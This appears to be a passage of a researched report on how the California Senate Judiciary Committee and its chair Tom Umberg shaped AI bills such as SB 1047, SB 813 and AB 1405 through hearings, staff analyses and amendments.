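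A bill can also fail in its second committee, but this seems to be rare. None of the 26 double-referred bills in the 2024 log failed there. Of these, 21 passed both committees, two failed in the first, one never got a hearing, and the Senate withdrew two from their second committee. This is a small sample, and some authors may have weakened their bills to get through. Still, Appropriations later stopped five of the 21 bills that passed both policy committees, so it was a much bigger obstacle than the second policy hearing.

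## What the committee and its chair did to AI bills

A committee chair decides when a bill gets a hearing and how long people can speak about it. The chair also asks the author for amendments and recommends how members should vote. Umberg influenced AI bills mostly through amendments.

### Running the hearings

Umberg's committee had little time for each bill. On 29 April 2025, when SB 7 and SB 813 were before it, the agenda had 57 bills, nine of them on the consent calendar, according to the CalMatters transcript. Umberg allowed two main witnesses on each side of a bill, with two minutes each. Anyone else could give only their name, organisation and position. Even with these limits, the main witnesses on the 48 bills not on the consent calendar could have spoken for more than six hours.

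Umberg kept the same limits on testimony for SB 1047. According to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing on 2 April 2024, he called it one of the most important bills of the year and said people had asked him to allow more testimony. He refused because the bill still had a long way to go and people could send their views in writing. When Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, ran over his two minutes, Umberg told him to wrap it up.

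Short hearings make letters and private conversations more important. Umberg said the committee had received only two letters against SB 1047, but he'd had "a bazillion phone calls". The committee's analysis lists nine opposing groups, so most of them probably signed a joint letter.

Authors usually agreed to the committee's amendments before presenting their bills. In April 2025, Roger Niello, chairing in Umberg's absence, asked Josh Becker whether he accepted the amendments to his energy bill before letting him begin. The chair's recommendation also seems to have been ready in advance. When Scott Wilk took over the 2024 hearing from Umberg, he couldn't find the recommendation on a bill by Monique Limón in his notes.

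### The SB 1047 analysis

The Senate Judiciary Committee's 38-page staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), examined a bill that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, about ten times as many as the largest models of the time. Before training one, a developer would have had to consider whether it could rule out "hazardous capabilities", such as helping people to make weapons that cause mass casualties or to do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill called ruling them out a positive safety determination, and developers who could do so would have had fewer duties.

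The staff broadly agreed with the bill's purpose. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had argued that the dangers had "no basis in reality". The staff answered that leading AI researchers and company executives had publicly warned of the same dangers. They also noted that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had promised the White House similar safeguards in 2023.

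Their first concern was the definition of AI. Dozens of AI bills were moving through the Legislature, and state law didn't define AI, so each bill could have defined it differently. The staff compared several definitions and wrote their own with Wiener and others. They took the phrase "engineered or machine-based system" from NIST, the US standards agency. Most of the rest came from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD describes AI as inferring from its input how to produce outputs.

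California law now has almost the same definition. AB 2885, a 2024 law by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, put it in the Government Code. The committee's analysis of a later bill, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), gives the wording. The law mainly differs from the committee's version in mentioning autonomy near the beginning rather than at the end. Neither NIST nor the OECD had combined these phrases, so the law's wording probably came from the committee's, although Assembly staff may have worked on it too.

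The analysis also dealt with an objection from an industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce. The coalition argued that the bill put developers in a "catch-22" because they couldn't train a model without a positive safety determination, and couldn't make that determination without training and testing the model.

The staff replied that the coalition had misread the bill. Before training, a developer only had to decide whether it could make a positive safety determination, and the staff expected that most couldn't. Those developers could still train their models, but they first had to protect the models against theft, make sure they could shut them down, and write a detailed safety plan.

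The staff were right about the text, but the objection had some basis. The bill also banned training if there was still an unreasonable risk that the model could cause critical harm, so developers would have had to judge that risk before the model existed. After the committee's vote, the Chamber still told its readers that developers would have to make a positive safety determination before training.

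The staff had criticisms of their own. The bill also covered models whose performance on common benchmarks matched that of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, but it didn't say who would choose the benchmarks. Developers had to follow "industry best practices" and other guidance that the bill described only in general terms. So many of its standards depended on what was "reasonable" that the staff worried about how people would interpret them.

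The staff also thought the bill needed stronger outside checks. It left developers to audit themselves and to bring in outsiders "as appropriate". The staff suggested allowing or requiring audits by the government or by accredited private auditors. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, had asked for something similar.

Despite these criticisms, the committee asked for only three small changes on 2 April: using its new definition of AI, correcting a drafting error and adding co-authors. Wiener promised to keep working on the other criticisms, and the committee passed the bill before he had fixed the problems its staff considered most important.

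### Umberg's questions to Wiener

Umberg raised many of the remaining problems at the hearing, and most of his questions were legal. The bill let the attorney general sue developers if there was "reasonable cause" to believe they had broken the law. Umberg asked whether this meant probable cause or reasonable suspicion, which are both established legal standards. Wiener agreed that the bill would have to define the term or drop it.

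Umberg also asked about joint and several liability, a rule that can make one defendant pay for harm that several caused. He worried that an American company with 1 per cent of the blame could have to pay the share of a foreign company with 99 per cent. Wiener offered to work on safeguards against such extreme cases.

Other questions were about how the law would work in practice. Umberg doubted that the state could have everything ready by 1 January 2025. He had also heard that the computing threshold would soon be out of date, and suggested letting the proposed Frontier Model Division change it. Wiener was willing to discuss both points, but he wanted the safety testing rules to take effect quickly.

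Umberg and Wiener disagreed openly about the bill's effect on small companies. Jess Meyers of Chamber of Progress argued that the bill favoured established companies because it treated new models more strictly than models based on existing ones. Umberg called this a legitimate concern and asked her for actual wording, "not a concept". Wiener said the argument was wrong and that he wasn't agreeing to amendments based on it.

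Umberg said Wiener had committed to resolving all the issues, then left before the vote. The committee kept the roll open so that he could vote later.

On 23 April, Wiener listed the resulting changes for the Governmental Organization Committee, according to the CalMatters transcript. The table compares his list with Umberg's questions.

| Umberg's concern | Change on Wiener's list |
|---|---|
| Vague "covered guidance" | Clearer definition |
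| Computing threshold may become outdated | The division can issue guidance on which models the law covers |
| Joint and several liability | Removed from the bill |
| Conflicting rules on good-faith errors | Clarified |
| A state agency drafting jury instructions | Clearer role for the Judicial Council |
| No mention of punitive damages | Added to what the attorney general can seek |
| Start date of 1 January 2025 | None |
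| Undefined "reasonable cause" | None |
| Possible advantage for big companies | None |

Six of Umberg's nine concerns led to a change on the list, which is strong evidence that he influenced the bill. Wiener was giving a short spoken summary, so he may have left out smaller changes. The list also included stronger procedures for whistleblowers and a clearer definition of an AI safety incident, a term that CalChamber had called vague, but not the outside audits that the staff had suggested.

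Some of the changes may not have solved the problem. Wiener said he had removed the section on joint and several liability because existing law covered it and would still apply. Removing it simplified the bill, but a company with a small share of the blame could still have had to pay other parties' shares of the damages.

Other members also had doubts. Dave Min, who had a background in banking law, asked whether California could hire regulators good enough to oversee AI. He pointed to the state's handling of the Silicon Valley Bank collapse and urged Wiener to concentrate on what the state could do well. Min also worried that companies might use a weak California law to argue against a federal one, but he voted for the bill. Niello didn't think California could prevent the dangers if other states and countries did nothing. He declined to vote no because he respected the effort and thought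 the bill might guide others.

### SB 813 and legal immunity

The committee made a bigger change to SB 813, a 2025 bill by Jerry McNerney that would have let private bodies chosen by the attorney general certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence in court unless the misconduct was intentional. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

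Senate Judiciary Committee staff argued in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) that this immunity would make companies less careful. They gave the example of a company that buys certified AI software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and uses the cars anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family couldn't hold the company or the software's developer liable. Companies would also have a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them could make the harm look intentional.

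The staff also doubted that the certifiers would be strict enough. Certifiers would compete for customers, which could push them to lower their standards, and they would audit their own independence from the AI industry. The attorney general could withdraw a certifier's approval but couldn't change its plan, and the staff were unsure whether the attorney general's office could monitor certifiers continuously.

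Supporters, including a group of academics and other AI experts, argued that AI was changing too quickly for traditional government agencies to regulate. They said independent experts could update safety standards faster, and legal protection would encourage companies to follow them. The staff agreed that outside evaluation was a good aim, but suggested that the trust a certificate brings might be enough of a reward.

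Industry groups and lawyers for injured people, who are usually on different sides, both opposed the bill. CalChamber and TechNet complained that the criteria were unclear and that industry was excluded from the certifying bodies. Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents the lawyers, objected to the immunity, arguing that courts could already consider a company's safety standards, so a careful company didn't need a special defence.

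McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer had taken due care. A court would start by assuming that the developer of a certified product had been careful, but the injured person could present evidence against this. The new wording protected only developers, not companies that used certified products. McNerney also agreed that the attorney general would write rules on certifiers' conflicts of interest.

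These amendments removed most of what the bill offered companies. Certification would still have helped a developer in court, but it could no longer defeat a strong case by itself. SB 813 passed the committee and went to Appropriations, where it remained on 1 July 2025, after that year's deadline for Senate bills to reach the Assembly.

The committee was more favourable to private auditing when it didn't come with legal immunity. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, would have made AI auditors register with the state before doing audits that state law required, and barred them from taking a job with a company within a year of auditing it. The staff called such audits a key tool, partly because the state had little expertise of its own.

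The analyses of SB 1047, SB 813 and AB 1405 all have Christian Kurpiewski's initials on them, so he probably wrote all three. One lawyer may therefore have had a large influence on the committee's consistent support for outside audits.

### Delayed bills

At least two technology bills spent months in the committee without a vote. One was AB 886, by Assembly member Buffy Wicks, which would have made large online platforms pay news publishers. It reached the committee in 2023, but Wicks postponed it to the next year. The committee held an informational hearing on the subject in December 2023 and passed the bill in June 2024. Wicks dropped it that August, after Google and the state agreed on a plan to fund journalism instead.

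Bauer-Kahan's AB 412 would have required AI developers to help copyright owners find out whether their work was in the training data. Bauer-Kahan made it a two-year bill in July 2025, while it was in the committee.

Neither bill lost a vote in the committee, and formally, each author chose to wait. But a chair can tell an author privately that a bill needs more work or doesn't have the votes, so it is hard to know how much of the delay Umberg caused.

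### Umberg's own technology bills

Umberg was interested in AI before he became chair. His 2019 bill, SB 444, would have asked the University of California to let its Berkeley and Irvine law schools develop AI tools for people without a lawyer. It died in the Assembly Higher Education Committee. In 2025 he wrote the bar exam audit bill and SB 44, which is about the data that brain-computer interfaces collect from people's brains.

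Senator Tom Umberg's most important AI bill was SB 574, the Court A.I. Protection Act, which passed the Legislature in 2026. The bill requires lawyers who use AI to keep confidential information out of it and review any work it produces, according to his office. It also bars arbitrators, who settle disputes outside court, from letting AI make their decisions.

On 30 September, Governor Newsom signed the law on lawyers' use of AI, along with several other AI bills. His office said the law stops lawyers from handing core work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). Carolino (2026) reported in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* that California is one of the first US states to regulate lawyers' use of generative AI explicitly.

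Another of his 2026 bills, SB 96, would stop music, podcast and social media video platforms from playing adverts louder than the content around them. It reached the governor on 1 September.

### His views and reputation

At the SB 1047 hearing, Umberg said he wanted to encourage entrepreneurs while protecting people from AI's harms. He thought California's rules would become the standard for the United States and perhaps beyond. He didn't want to write technical measures into law when they might soon be wrong, because nobody ten years earlier could have foreseen how powerful AI would become. He was also wary of leaving courts to work out what unclear laws meant.

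Wiener thanked Umberg and his staff for the time they had spent on SB 1047, some of it before Wiener introduced the bill. A year later, Becker thanked them for their work on his energy bill. Both senators needed the committee's votes, so their thanks are weak evidence of what they thought of Umberg.

A compliment from a bill's opponent is more informative. At the 2024 hearing, Cliff Berg, a lobbyist for debt collectors, opposed Limón's medical debt bill but thanked Umberg and Limón for a change that limited its penalties. CalChamber's article on SB 1047 strongly criticised the bill but not Umberg or his handling of it.
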